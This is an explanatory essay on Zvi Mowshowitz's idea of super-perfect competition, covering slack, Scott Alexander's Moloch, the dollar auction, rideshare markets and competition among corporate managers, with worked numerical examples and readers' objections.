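# Super-perfect competition: Zvi Mowshowitz's account of competition that destroys all slack

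## Perfect competition, Moloch and slack

Super-perfect competition resembles the perfect competition of economics textbooks, except that producers cannot freely enter or leave the market. They therefore produce too much, prices fall below the break-even point, and those who lose money cannot quit. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz proposed the term in a December 2019 blog post, *Perfect Competition*.

The post assumes readers know the textbook model of perfect competition, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves all the competitors worse off, and Mowshowitz's earlier idea of "slack".

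### The textbook model

The textbook chapter *Perfect Competition and Why It Matters* gives four conditions for perfect competition: many firms sell identical products, there are many buyers and sellers, everyone has the information they need to choose well, and firms can enter and leave without restriction. Mowshowitz uses a longer list that adds costless transport and the same marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) for every producer.

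A wheat farmer in such a market might face a going price of $5 a bushel. If she asks $5.10, nobody buys, because every buyer knows her neighbour sells identical wheat for $5. She has no reason to ask $4.90, since she can sell all she grows at $5. Economists call her a price taker. She can decide only how much to grow, and she gains by growing more until the next bushel would cost her $5. Every other farmer does the same, so price equals marginal cost, the cost of the last bushel. The argument can fail if one of the conditions is missing. For example, a farmer can charge more than her last bushel cost if buyers prefer her wheat or she is the only seller within a day's drive.

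Even when the price equals marginal cost, farmers can make good money on their earlier bushels, which cost less to grow. If they do, free entry lets outsiders start growing wheat, so supply grows and the price drops. If farmers are losing money, free exit lets some of them quit, so supply shrinks and the price recovers. The price settles when wheat pays exactly as well as the next-best use of the farmer's money and time, which economists call zero economic profit.

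The phrase is easy to misread. JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, explains that an owner with zero economic profit still earns as much as she could in any other market, and so has no incentive to leave. The confusion comes from there being several measures of how well a business is doing:

- Accounting profit is revenue minus the bills.
- Economic profit also subtracts what the owner's work and money would have earned elsewhere.
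- Producer surplus is what a producer receives above the least she would have accepted for supplying the good. Costs she must pay whether or not she produces do not enter into it.

A textbook table, *Comparing Accounting Versus Economic Profits from Operating a Business*, gives figures for the first two. To get the third, suppose the owner has already committed to the lease and insurance for the year and cannot withdraw her investment before the year ends.

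| | Accounting profit | Economic profit | Producer surplus this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Wages, goods, utilities, supplies | −$75,000 | −$75,000 | −$75,000 |
| Lease and insurance | −$25,000 | −$25,000 | not counted |
| Salary from a job she turned down | not counted | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| Return on her money elsewhere | not counted | −$10,000 | not counted |
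| Result | $20,000 | −$30,000 | $5,000 |

In the same year, the business has an accounting profit of $20,000, an economic loss of $30,000 and a surplus of $5,000. The owner stays open for now because she is $5,000 better off than if she shut. When the lease runs out, she can also avoid the other $35,000 in costs, so she closes and takes the job. If revenue were $150,000, her economic profit would be zero, but she would take home $50,000 and have no reason to move.

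Mowshowitz first writes that perfect competition destroys all producer surplus, and then, more precisely, that it sets economic profits to zero. In the long run, these are equivalent only if all producers have the same costs and can hire labour, land and machines in any quantity without raising their price. A farmer on unusually good soil can keep a surplus while the farmer on the worst soil in use just breaks even. The difference between the two claims matters to the argument that perfect competition leaves people with nothing.

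No real market meets all the conditions, as Mowshowitz stresses. When he searched the web for an example, the top result gave farmers' markets, which he had already chosen as his most detailed example of *imperfect* competition. He also points out that perfect competition is tame in some ways, because nobody competes to make a different or better product, or to plan further ahead than the others.

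### Meditations on Moloch

Mowshowitz set out to answer Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander takes the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He uses it for competitive pressure that makes everyone sacrifice something they value, though they would all prefer that nobody did. He does not think anyone is behind the pressure, and he pictures the system as an agent to show how little it behaves like one.

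The essay describes fourteen scenarios, including arms races, cancer and fish farms that pollute the lake they share. The closest to the textbook model is a garment maker in a cutthroat industry who runs a sweatshop and sells at a minimal profit. He might like to pay his workers more. But suppose a shirt sells for $10 and costs $10 to make, counting the owner's own time and money. If a raise adds 50 cents to the cost, he must either charge $10.50 and lose his customers to a rival, or lose 50 cents on every shirt until he goes bankrupt. His rivals may also want to pay more, but none of them can without an ironclad guarantee that the others won't undercut them. Someone looking at the whole industry could see that all the firms should raise wages together, but no firm inside it can make that happen.

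Alexander draws a general rule from such cases. When people compete for one thing, they sometimes get a chance to gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take it prosper, and the rest copy them or disappear. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but what they sacrificed is gone. In ten of his scenarios, competition is fierce enough for this process to finish. In the other four, which concern education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress, competition is weaker and the result is persistent waste.

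Alexander gives four reasons why life is not much worse than it is. One is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it live in plenty until others arrive and multiply. He thinks humanity is now living through a similar windfall, with room for art and philosophy that do not help anyone compete. Another reason is physical limits. A slave owner who denied his slaves food and sleep would get less work out of them, so cruelty stops being useful to him at some point short of the worst imaginable.

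His third reason is that some competitions reward things people want. An Ethiopian coffee plantation fighting for survival still has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. Alexander considers this link fragile. If the owners find a pesticide that raises yields but slowly poisons customers without their knowledge, they can keep selling coffee while harming the people who drink it. Similarly, if five workers turn up for every job, the owners can fill their jobs without offering good wages.

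The fourth reason is coordination, meaning agreements and a way to enforce them. Governments are the obvious example, but Alexander also counts guilds, religions, friendships and students who shun cheats. He sees only coordination as a good reason for hope, because he expects technology to erode the other three. Drugs and machines can overcome the body's limits, faster reproduction can use up any windfall, and robots can make workers unnecessary. Even coordination is shaky, because the people who run governments and guilds compete for votes and posts.

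*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, calls this too pessimistic. It argues that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that the outcome would be different if they were 95% selfish. That is probably right where a little goodwill is enough to make people keep a promise, or where customers will pay extra for decently made shirts. It applies less to the garment maker Alexander describes, who is not selfish to begin with but has no margin to be generous with.

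### Slack

Mowshowitz calls such a margin slack, which he defined in 2017 as "the absence of binding constraints on behavior". Project managers already used the word for the time a task can slip before it delays anything else, and he extended it to life in general. A person with slack can recover from a mistake, turn down a bad trade and wait for a better one, try things that may not work, invest for the long term, stand by a friend, or play a game for fun. Without slack she can do none of this, and her position tends to get worse because she has to accept whatever is on offer now.

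Mowshowitz also discusses how people lose slack. The phrase "you can afford it" makes him angry because it encourages people to ignore every limit they have not yet reached, and people who live that way soon reach all of them. The problem is worse when others treat slack as a sign of disloyalty. His example is Maya Millennial, a character from another writer's essay, who spends all her spare time and money on looking successful because a free evening would suggest that she was not trying.

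Readers objected that the definition of slack just sounds like "freedom", and one suggested tying it to spare resources instead. Mowshowitz thought that was too narrow, since someone who has to wear a suit and tie lacks slack in that respect, but it would be odd to say they are short of a resource. Mowshowitz also resisted using "freedom" because the word has too many other meanings.

The word "binding" provides a better answer to the objection. A law against sleeping under bridges applies to rich and poor alike, but it does not bind a rich man, because he has a house to sleep in. He has slack because he has a buffer. He could also have got slack by finding a way round the law or having it repealed, but only repeal would make him freer in the ordinary political sense. Slack also covers limits that people choose, such as a promise to attend a daughter's recital, which few people would call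 a loss of liberty.

Removing a constraint can even reduce slack. When a town lifts a ban on Sunday opening, every shopkeeper is freer than before. But if one opens on Sunday and takes customers from the rest, the others have to open too, and they all lose their day off. They have less slack because lifting the ban gave them another way to compete.

Slack is hard to measure. One proposal treats it as distance from one's constraints and combines spare resources by the formula 1/slack² = 1/time² + 1/money² + 1/energy², with a further term for anything else that matters. The scarcest resource then dominates. Someone with 10 units of spare time, 0.1 of spare money and plenty of everything else has a slack of about 0.1. This captures how a lack of money can dominate a person's life. The formula seems wrong at the extremes, though, because a person with no spare money and long free evenings can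 still choose how to spend them. It may work better in a market, where a shopkeeper keeps her free evenings only until a rival finds a way to use his to lower prices.

Alexander later took up the term in *Studies On Slack* (2020), which credits Mowshowitz. It uses Moloch for total competition and Slack for its total absence, and argues that evolution works best somewhere between them. Without competition, a few animals might develop eyes by chance, but eyes would not spread. This use of "slack" differs slightly from the 2017 one, because it describes the surroundings rather than something a person has.

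### The question behind the series

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, posted on 28 December 2019, Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's scenarios and finds that most have not played out as feared, although very little should be left by now if competition strips away everything it does not reward. Coffee is not regularly poisoned. Dollar auctions, in which bidders can end up paying far more than a dollar for a dollar bill, are not widespread online. Most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and employers do not often pay only the minimum wage.

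He thinks people overlook this because they picture the world as perfectly competitive, at least over time. One of his examples is a comment about a king with five districts and twenty competent managers who trust each other. The king could rule his five districts well, but he sends ten or fifteen of the managers to conquer more land and accepts worse government at home, because he believes an empire willing to make that trade would otherwise outcompete him. This reasoning holds if the king has no margin at all, but if he has some, he can refuse the trade and still survive.

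Mowshowitz's list is quick and impressionistic, has no figures, and more or less gives up on Congress. It is still enough to defeat the claim that competitors *must* make any sacrifice they *can* make for an advantage. It is much weaker against Alexander's view that the present is a windfall that will run out, because we would see the same things during a windfall. Mowshowitz partly concedes this, since he does not expect these defences to hold against artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimising process. He also suspects, though he admits he has not justified it, that people mostly give up slack so that others can see them do it, and hardly ever because it is more efficient.

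Alexander's essay has a second god, Elua, who stands for art, love and other soft things, and whose enemies keep meeting with unfortunate accidents. Mowshowitz's post ends by asking how Elua manages this, and his seventeen-post sequence *Immoral Mazes* is his attempt at an answer. *Perfect Competition* is the third post, after an introduction and *Moloch Hasn't Won*, and describes the extreme case that people who despair have in mind. The fourth, *Imperfect Competition*, followed on 30 December 2019 and covers the kinds of markets people usually encounter. Most of the remaining posts are about what he calls immoral mazes, large organisations with many layers of management in which managers give up everything else to advance. He believes the competition for promotion inside them is super-perfect.

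## Competition that producers cannot leave

In *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz removes free entry and exit from the textbook model to get super-perfect competition. He keeps most of the other conditions, including the assumption that buyers see the products as interchangeable. Firms have no slack in either model, but they at least break even under perfect competition, whereas under super-perfect competition they lose money and "can't even quit the game".

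Something has to keep firms producing at a loss. Mowshowitz lists trickery, force, mandates, exploitation of biases, false perceptions, the cost of exit, rapid change in technology or regulation, and predatory competition for future market power. A government can order a railway to keep running an empty line, and a mine may stay open because closing it would oblige the owner to clean up the site. But a restaurant owner who stays in business because he overrates his cooking can leave as soon as he sees his mistake.

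### Too many firms

The markets Mowshowitz has in mind are overcrowded, which seems to contradict his definition, in which entry is not free. Barriers to entry should protect the firms already inside and let them do rather well, as a limit of fifty licences does for a town's taxi owners. Mowshowitz explains that firms paid to enter because they expected competition to ease later and let them make profits. When too many firms enter for this reason, competition does not ease as they expected.

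So "free" entry has to mean entry that costs nothing, and a market without free entry can still be open to anyone willing to pay. The cost may even attract early firms, since it will discourage later ones once there is money to be made. But only the difficulty of leaving explains why the excess persists. In his *Mazes Sequence Summary* of May 2020, Mowshowitz describes super-perfect competition as having costly exit and no longer mentions entry.

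Suppose each firm makes one unit a year, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of firms. Each firm spends $20 a year on labour and materials, and its machine costs another $20 a year in capital. If firms can enter and leave freely, there will be 60 of them and the price will be $40, which just covers both costs.

Now suppose 75 firms bought machines at about the same time, each without knowing the others' plans. At a price of $25, a firm has $5 left after running costs to put towards the $20 for its machine, so it is $15 a year worse off than if it had never entered. But if nobody will buy a used machine, it would lose the full $20 by shutting down. It therefore stays until the machine wears out and then does not replace it, so this ordinary overcapacity gradually disappears.

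With 85 firms the price is $15, which is below running costs. A firm now loses $5 a year by operating, so its sunk costs no longer give it a reason to stay. It might still stay because leaving is expensive. If closing costs $30 in severance and cleanup, a firm that expects four more bad years will accept $20 of losses to avoid that cost, but one that expects eight will close because staying would lose it $40.

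The firm might also hope to outlast its rivals. If 40 of them failed, the other 45 could sell at $55 and earn $35 each above their running costs. But at $55 a newcomer could buy a machine and still make $15 after all its costs, so firms would enter until the price fell back to $40. Such high earnings last only if something keeps newcomers out, such as a patent or a network of users that is hard to copy.

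| Firms | Price | Left after running costs, per firm | Economic profit per firm | Total gain to buyers | Total gain to firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $40 | $20 | $0 | $1,770 | $0 |
| 75 | $25 | $5 | −$15 | $2,775 | −$1,125 |
| 85 | $15 | −$5 | −$25 | $3,570 | −$2,125 |

A buyer's gain is the difference between the most he would have paid and the price. The first buyer would have paid $99, the next $98, and so on.

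Mowshowitz writes that super-perfect competition destroys more than all producer surplus. In the example, this is true only with more than 80 firms. With between 60 and 80 firms, they make an economic loss but keep operating because they still have some surplus once they own their machines.

He also offers a scale on which 0 is a monopolist who charges each customer the most that customer will pay, 1 is perfect competition, and anything above 1 is super-perfect. He does not say what the scale measures. It could be the buyers' share of the total gain to buyers and firms together, but it cannot be output, because such a monopolist would sell 60 units, the same as under perfect competition. The monopolist keeps the whole $1,770 gain, so the buyers' share is 0. With 60 competing firms the share is 1. With 75 firms the buyers gain $2,775 out of a total of only $1,650, a share of about 1.7, and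 with 85 firms the share is about 2.5. Buyers get more than the total gain because part of what they get comes from the firms' losses. The total also shrinks, because each extra unit costs $40 to make and no buyer values it that highly.

In the 2020 summary, Mowshowitz argues that leaving almost always costs something, so markets that look perfectly competitive are really super-perfect and their participants continuously lose ground. This does not follow, because if the 60 firms in the example faced a closing cost of $30, they would still break even while they stayed open, and anyone who foresaw the cost would be slower to enter. Losses also require too many firms, because of a shared mistake, a fall in demand or coercion.

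### The dollar auction

Mowshowitz says the dollar auction also involves super-perfect competition. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay his bid and gets nothing.

Ann bids 5 cents, hoping to make 95. Bob does not want her to get the dollar so cheaply, so he bids 10, Ann bids 15, and so on. When Ann bids 55 cents against Bob's 50, they owe $1.05 between them, so the auctioneer is now certain to profit. But each of them can still come out ahead, so neither has a reason to stop.

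Ann then bids 95 cents against Bob's 90. If Bob stops, he loses 90 cents. If he bids a dollar and wins, he breaks even, so he bids. Ann would now lose 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents if she bid $1.05 and Bob gave up, so she bids $1.05. Bob would lose a dollar by stopping and 10 cents by winning at $1.10, so he bids again.

At every step, a bidder who is behind can add 10 cents to his own last bid for a chance at a dollar. That is worth doing if he thinks the other bidder has more than a one in ten chance of giving up. The amount he has already bid does not matter, because he owes it whether he stops or continues. The same reasoning applies at $5 as well as at 50 cents, so the bidding ends only when someone runs out of money or stops believing that the other will quit.

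Ann and Bob are free to leave the auction, and they would owe nothing more if they did. They stay because raising the bid once more always looks cheap compared with the prize. They are in the position of the firms that hope to outlast their rivals, rather than that of a mine owner who cannot afford to close.

### Rideshares and airlines

Mowshowitz calls the online rideshare market a "clean" example. When he wrote, the two large American companies, Uber and Lyft, were losing money. Uber reported an operating loss of about $8.6 billion for 2019, although several billion of that came from share awards to staff when it went public. Lyft reported a net loss of $2.6 billion. Both had spent heavily on discounts and driver bonuses to win a market they hoped would become profitable later.

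Mowshowitz also claims that such competition often leads to oligopoly, and the later history of American ride-hailing is consistent with this. Smaller rivals such as Sidecar and Juno closed, which left Uber and Lyft with nearly all the country's app-booked rides. Uber reported its first annual operating profit as a public company, $1.1 billion, for 2023, and Lyft reported its first annual net profit, about $23 million, for 2024.

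The rest of the definition fits less well. Uber's rides business earned about $2 billion in 2019 before central overheads, share awards and some other costs, so it was closer to the case of 75 firms, which cover their running costs, than to the case of 85. Companies were also free to leave. Sidecar and Juno did, and Uber itself gave up China in 2016 in return for a stake in Didi, its rival there. Investors kept funding losses because they expected profits later. If they were right, the losses were an investment, though a very expensive one, since Uber's accumulated losses were still about $30 billion at the end of 2023. Two companies with famous apps are also very different from the textbook's many small sellers. The drivers are more like those sellers, but they can leave by switching off the app.

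Airlines, which Mowshowitz says qualified at least at times in the past, are a better example of blocked exit. Most of the largest American carriers went through bankruptcy between 2002 and 2011. Bankruptcy law let them keep flying while they shed debts, so loss-making capacity stayed in the market. Mergers then left four carriers with most of the domestic traffic.

### The job market for managers

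The sequence applies the concept mainly to immoral mazes. Mowshowitz treats the managers in them as producers who sell themselves, and their bosses as the buyers. Qualified candidates outnumber the posts. They can't easily undercut each other on salary, but they can offer longer hours, a willingness to move abroad, or friendships and hobbies chosen to suit the boss.

He draws mostly on *Moral Mazes*, the sociologist Robert Jackall's book about American corporate managers in the 1980s. In *Moral Mazes Redux*, Jackall (2009) looks back on that research and describes companies where success depends on how others interpret a manager's performance. Upper-level managers have proven and roughly equal abilities, and credit and blame often seem arbitrary to them. Few bureaucracies formally track who made a mistake, so a rising manager can move on before the consequences arrive and let a successor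 take the blame.

Mowshowitz argues that if the bosses believe all the candidates are equally able, they will not choose on ability. If they cannot measure what a manager has achieved, they will not choose on results either. They can see who stays late and who agrees to relocate, so the candidates compete on visible sacrifice and office politics. Mowshowitz thinks the belief in equal ability is "completely bonkers", since some managers are far better than others at every level. But a manager gains nothing from being better if nobody above him thinks it possible, and a reputation for brilliance can even make him seem a threat.

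Most markets are gentler than this because sellers differ and buyers do not know everything. In January 2020, Mowshowitz went through a list of such protections and argued that a maze removes nearly all of them:

- A shop can live off loyal customers or a convenient location. A manager who refuses to move to another city looks uncommitted.
- A craftsman can specialise. Above a certain level, managers assume that everyone has the same complete set of skills apart from politics, and specialist knowledge counts against a candidate because it suggests that his career has stalled.
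- A manufacturer suffers if its cars break down after five years. By the time a manager's shortcuts come to light, nobody connects them with him.
- Many sellers give up some income to work in the way they like. A manager who lets such preferences show loses ground to one who does not.

He admits that this explains only the bind that managers are in, and leaves open how everyone came to hold such strange beliefs.

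The competition he describes is close to the dollar auction, because all the candidates make sacrifices and only one wins. Suppose five managers have equal chances of a promotion worth $100,000 to each of them. If each gives up evenings and weekends that he values at $30,000, together they sacrifice $150,000 worth of free time. A one in five chance at the promotion is worth only $20,000, so each would have done better to stay out. But a manager who has already given up $25,000 worth of free time will compare only the remaining $5,000 with the $20,000 his chance is worth, and so find it worthwhile to continue.

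### Whether managers are really stuck

John Wentworth, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, the online forum where Mowshowitz also published the sequence, accepted the case for nearly perfect competition among managers. But he asked what stops them from leaving, since super-perfect competition requires a barrier to exit. Mowshowitz answered that managers who quit lose everything they have invested, including their connections, and that their income "drops through the floor". He added that they have changed themselves in ways that make leaving painful, and have missed the chance to learn how to work anywhere else.

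Wentworth replied that most of these are not exit costs. An exit cost is a one-time cost caused by leaving, such as a cancellation fee. Past investment is gone whether the manager stays or not. Salary and friends at work are benefits of the job, so someone who stays for them is staying because he prefers to. Wentworth's girlfriend, for example, was close to her colleagues at Google, which he regarded as a benefit of her job. He acknowledged two real exit costs, the pain of leaving for people who have reshaped themselves around the job and the loss of income between jobs, but pointed out that anyone who changes jobs can face the second.

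The distinction affects who counts as trapped. Suppose a manager values her job at $100,000 a year and her best alternative at $70,000. She stays because the job is better, so she isn't trapped, even if she complains about it. Now suppose she values the job at only $60,000 a year, but switching would cost her $25,000. If she plans to retire in two years, she is stuck, because the better job would gain her only $20,000 before the switching cost. If she had three years left, it would gain her $30,000, and moving would be worthwhile.

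Wentworth's definition is right, but it does not refute Mowshowitz's argument. A manager who has spent twenty years learning the politics of one company may have few skills that anyone else will pay for. Staying is then her best choice, but she may still be worse off than if she had never started. The 75 firms are in the same position, since they lose money compared with never having entered but are right to stay. Wentworth's objection does defeat the stronger claim that managers would be better off elsewhere and can't get there. Mowshowitz also undermines that claim when he urges people in mazes to quit if at all possible and says that quitting is easier than they think. On that view, they stay mostly because of false perceptions.

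He also describes a way to stop competing without resigning. Past a certain level, a manager who visibly gives up on promotion and no longer threatens anyone can usually keep his post and have some life outside it. If many managers can do this, only those who still want to win remain in the competition. When another reader asked why middle management should be harder to leave than other jobs, Mowshowitz replied that free exit would protect managers, but that its absence is common everywhere and does not set them apart. He named the difficulty of measuring their work as a big factor in the difference.

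Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, was more sympathetic. He thought that if a company leads people to believe they are getting a good deal, and they discover too late that it was a bad one, that should count as an artificial barrier to exit. Wentworth found this interesting but thought it had nothing to do with competition. Arnold also suggested that the term is flawed because it implies a single range from imperfect through perfect to super-perfect. He proposed measuring how perfect the competition is separately from how high the barriers to exit are.

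Sixty firms with a high closing cost can break even for years, while 85 firms with no closing cost will soon drop to 80. Arnold's version is better because a single number cannot distinguish these cases. Nor can a single number show that managers may face very intense competition but only ordinary difficulty in leaving, which is roughly the conclusion of the exchange with Wentworth.

### The evidence from companies

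Several readers did not recognise what Mowshowitz describes at all. One said his father was a middle manager at a very large corporation, with about eight levels between the ordinary staff and the chief executive. The father worked fewer hours than his son and refused a request to relocate, but was later promoted. But another reader's wife, a senior manager at a large non-profit, had encountered much of what Mowshowitz describes, including pressure to answer messages at all hours. A vice-president there kept his job after a programme he seemed to have made up brought in a thousandth of the revenue he had projected.

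Readers of later posts on the subject gave similar reports. One reader, commenting on Gordon Seidoh Worley's *How Real Moral Mazes in Bay Area Startups* (2022), had friends at many large companies and wrote that all of these companies had parts that sounded horrible and parts that were pretty reasonable. The reader advised judging a job by the two or three levels of management directly above it. Someone with more than ten years in middle management, commenting on Arnold's *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* (2023), had seen things like many of the post's anecdotes happen and agreed that they were a problem.

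Some of the disagreement may be about the size of the hierarchy. Mowshowitz at first wrote that the companies in the book had at least 25 levels of management. Readers pointed out that these were pay grades, and that a chain of command 25 levels deep would need some 33 million employees even if each manager had only two subordinates. He corrected the mistake and said that the important difference is between one to three levels and five or more. This distinction would exclude many jobs that people call middle management, though the father's job would still count.

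Jackall's fieldwork is the most systematic evidence available. He mainly studied a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm. He also drew on material from 36 corporations that refused him full access, and on case studies of 18 whistleblowers. He spent long enough with the managers to learn how they thought promotion worked, and their accounts support Mowshowitz's claims that managers are perceived as equal in ability and that success is only weakly linked to results. However, a study of three main companies in the 1980s cannot show how common such conditions are, and the whistleblowers came from organisations where something had already gone wrong. Jackall also attributes the behaviour to bureaucracy, which rewards people for adapting to their superiors, and does not use a model of competition.

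Neither Jackall's account nor the readers' stories can show whether managers lose more than they gain, or whether they would leave if leaving carried no penalty. That would require something like comparing managers who quit with similar ones who stayed. Mowshowitz says that no part of the sequence is based on studies, and that he would not know how to run one even if he had the money. His view that people who leave mazes often have no idea how to do other work comes from his own experience and that of people he knows.

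## Why lost slack is said to destroy value, and what protects it

In *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz makes a much larger claim than that competing firms end up with no margin. Following Alexander, he holds that perfect competition destroys everything people value except the thing they compete on. If that thing has a compact definition, he adds, competition destroys all value. His argument, put together from the post and his replies to readers, runs:

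1. Competition rewards one thing, X, such as growing wheat cheaply.
2. If the pressure is strong enough, competitors have to give up any Y that uses resources without helping them achieve X.
3. What people value has many parts. Some of them do not help with X, and losing even one can ruin the whole.
4. So strong enough competition for X destroys all value.

The argument does not depend on whether firms can leave the market, since they have no slack in either case.

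### What a firm can afford

Suppose a furniture maker's full cost is $40 a chair, including normal pay for her own work and the money she has invested. At a price of $45, she can spend $5 a chair on something no buyer sees, such as keeping on an old employee who has slowed down. At $40, she can keep him only by earning less than she could elsewhere. At $35, she is losing money before she spends anything on him.

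Competition doesn't eliminate Y if Y pays for itself. For example, workers demand extra pay for dangerous jobs. The economics website Econlib (2015) puts these premiums at about $245 billion a year in the United States (in 2004 dollars), or 5% of all wages. An employer who makes his factory safer can pay lower wages, so even a ruthless one will install guard rails until the next rail costs more than it saves. But workers can only demand a premium for dangers they know about. If nobody knows that the dust in the factory is harmful, the employer saves nothing on wages by removing it.

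Buyers may also learn to pay for Y, which then becomes part of X. If the furniture maker can prove that her timber comes from a well-managed forest, and buyers will pay $3 more for such a chair, she can spend the extra $3 on better timber however fierce the competition is.

Even without such help, she could keep the old employee on by giving up some of her own pay, which is part of the $40. No rival can stop her from doing that. So the second step requires not only zero economic profit but also owners who have nothing left to give up, or investors who will move their money as soon as it could earn more elsewhere.

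### The fragility of value

Mowshowitz calls his conclusion "mathematically true" but offers no proof. The argument depends most on its third step, because without it competition might destroy some valuable things and leave the rest. When readers pressed him, he said he was relying on the claim that value is fragile, and accepted that they could reasonably reply that nobody had proved it.

The claim comes from *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another mind has every human value except concern for conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, though he does not think this is true of every value.

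One reply is that boredom evolved because it is useful, so any mind that succeeds will have it. Yudkowsky answers that an efficient mind would explore only until further searching stopped being worthwhile, and then repeat the best thing it had found. People want novelty even when it has no further use. His answer is convincing for a world that has stopped changing, but exploration stays useful as long as the world keeps changing, so competition might then preserve something close to curiosity.

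Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make the idea more precise in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth averages 0.74, but the product is only 0.07. If five factors each vary at random between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03, and even a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034. They find that most plausible moral views make very good futures hard to reach for this or a similar reason. The main exceptions are views that put a low ceiling on how much good humanity can add and let good things cancel out bad ones before the ceiling applies.

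This is still weaker than what Mowshowitz needs, because the product is zero only if one of the factors is exactly zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures against the best that humanity could achieve, so a future with 3% of that value might be wonderful by present standards.

Yudkowsky's case also differs from a market, because he worries about a mind that lacks some value and controls the whole future. When chair makers can no longer afford to keep on old employees, they and their neighbours still care about those employees and can help them with money from elsewhere. The third step therefore applies to markets only if competition leaves people without spare money everywhere at once.

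### When buyers are also competitors

In a single market, buyers gain what producers lose. If the price of a chair falls from $45 to $40, each buyer has $5 more for whatever he cares about. Brendan Long, a LessWrong reader, thought Mowshowitz had missed this because he was using "value" to mean something like monopoly rents, the extra income a seller gets when nobody else can supply the good. In Long's example, someone opens the first apple orchard in a world of orange growers and charges high prices. Then other people get the seeds, and anyone can grow apples. The first grower loses her extra income, but everyone else gets cheap apples and incomes become more equal.

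Mowshowitz replied to such objections that he did not mean profit when he said "value". Long is right about the apples, but if the first grower spent some of her extra income on a hedgerow full of birds, the hedgerow may disappear, and people who save money on apples will not necessarily spend it on birds.

To remove the buyers' gain as well, Mowshowitz imagines a world in which all consumers are also producers in perfectly competitive markets. Cheap apples are no use to people with nothing to spend. He describes this as an "incredibly strong and alien assumption" and draws several consequences from it:

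- Wages fall to bare subsistence. Economists once called this the Iron Law of Wages, and expected it to work slowly, as better-paid workers had more children who then competed for jobs. Mowshowitz thinks it would happen at once, because production scales so perfectly in this world that labour can never be short.
- Capital earns nothing, because the amount of it has to stay constant over time.
- Anyone who spends money on something unproductive permanently uses up savings. Children count as unproductive, since people without them will do the same job for less.

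He calls the result "a Disneyland with no children", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for a society full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them. He suggests one could even argue this has begun in countries where birth rates are below replacement. Readers pointed out that poorer countries, and poorer people within each country, usually have more children, which is the opposite of what his explanation predicts.

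The childless world also conflicts with the Iron Law. In the classical theory, a subsistence wage has to cover the cost of raising the next generation of workers. If it does not, labour becomes scarce within a few decades and wages rise. Mowshowitz writes later in the post that a steady state needs enough surplus to raise the next generation.

He also limits the claim. Worlds given over to perfect competition lose all value "to those within them", but outsiders can still benefit from what such worlds produce. He even recommends nearly perfect competition as an efficient way to make something useful, if it is confined to a small, closed-off area with few people in it. For example, a fiercely competitive market for screws is not a tragedy if the people who make them still have lives outside work.

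### Do wages fall to subsistence?

Wentworth, who had asked what stops managers from leaving, also objected that people with zero economic profit may still live very well if their alternatives pay well. Mowshowitz answered that once all the alternatives are perfectly competitive, they pay next to nothing too. Wentworth replied that competition alone cannot push pay that low, because it also takes a great abundance of workers.

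Perfect competition can push wages up or down, depending on whether workers or jobs are scarce. Suppose each farm worker adds $60 a day to the harvest and needs $20 a day to live. If there are 100 workers and jobs for 120, farmers who are short of workers outbid each other until the wage reaches $60. If there are 150 workers and only 100 jobs, the unemployed offer to work for less until the wage falls to $20.

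More children could turn the first case into the second, but Wentworth noted that for two centuries higher incomes have generally led to fewer children. He allowed that cultures with large families might eventually make up most of the population and bring wages down. Mowshowitz asked where the unmet demand for labour would come from in a static world. The workers are an obvious source, since people who earn $60 a day will want to spend it.

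Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, added that land would remain valuable even if wages fell to subsistence, so landlords could be the children in Disneyland. Mowshowitz replied that land is just another kind of capital. If other investments earn nothing, people will bid up the price of land until it earns nothing either. But a higher price lowers only the percentage return. A field that brings in $1,000 a year returns 5% if it costs $20,000 and 1% if it costs $100,000, but its owner has $1,000 a year to live on either way. Mowshowitz also answered that there would be few landlords. This is a better reply, but even a few people with comfortable lives are enough to show that *some* value survives.

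Mowshowitz reworded the post in response to these criticisms, making the claim about producers more precise and explaining more of his reasoning about wages and capital. He also conceded that his model differs from the standard one that uses these terms, and that it relies on unstated assumptions which mattered more to his conclusions than he had first realised. He then stopped debating the point because the later posts do not need it. He seems right about that, since managers can ruin their lives competing for promotion even if wages elsewhere are high.

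### A formal model of neglected work

Economics has a more careful version of the second step. *Bonus Culture*, by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2013), models employers who compete for talented workers. Each worker does one task that the employer can measure, such as making trading profits, and one that the employer cannot, such as avoiding hidden risks or helping colleagues. Effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. Workers do some of the unmeasured task because they care about it, but a higher bonus for the measured task draws them away from it. Some workers are also more talented at the measured task, and employers cannot tell which.

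Suppose a talented trader makes his firm $30,000 a year more than an ordinary one for the same effort, and the best bonus, allowing for the neglected work, is 50% of trading profits. The talented trader gets $15,000 of the extra profit as a bonus, and rival firms will offer him the other $15,000 as salary. But ordinary traders would then ask for the same contract, and firms would lose money on them.

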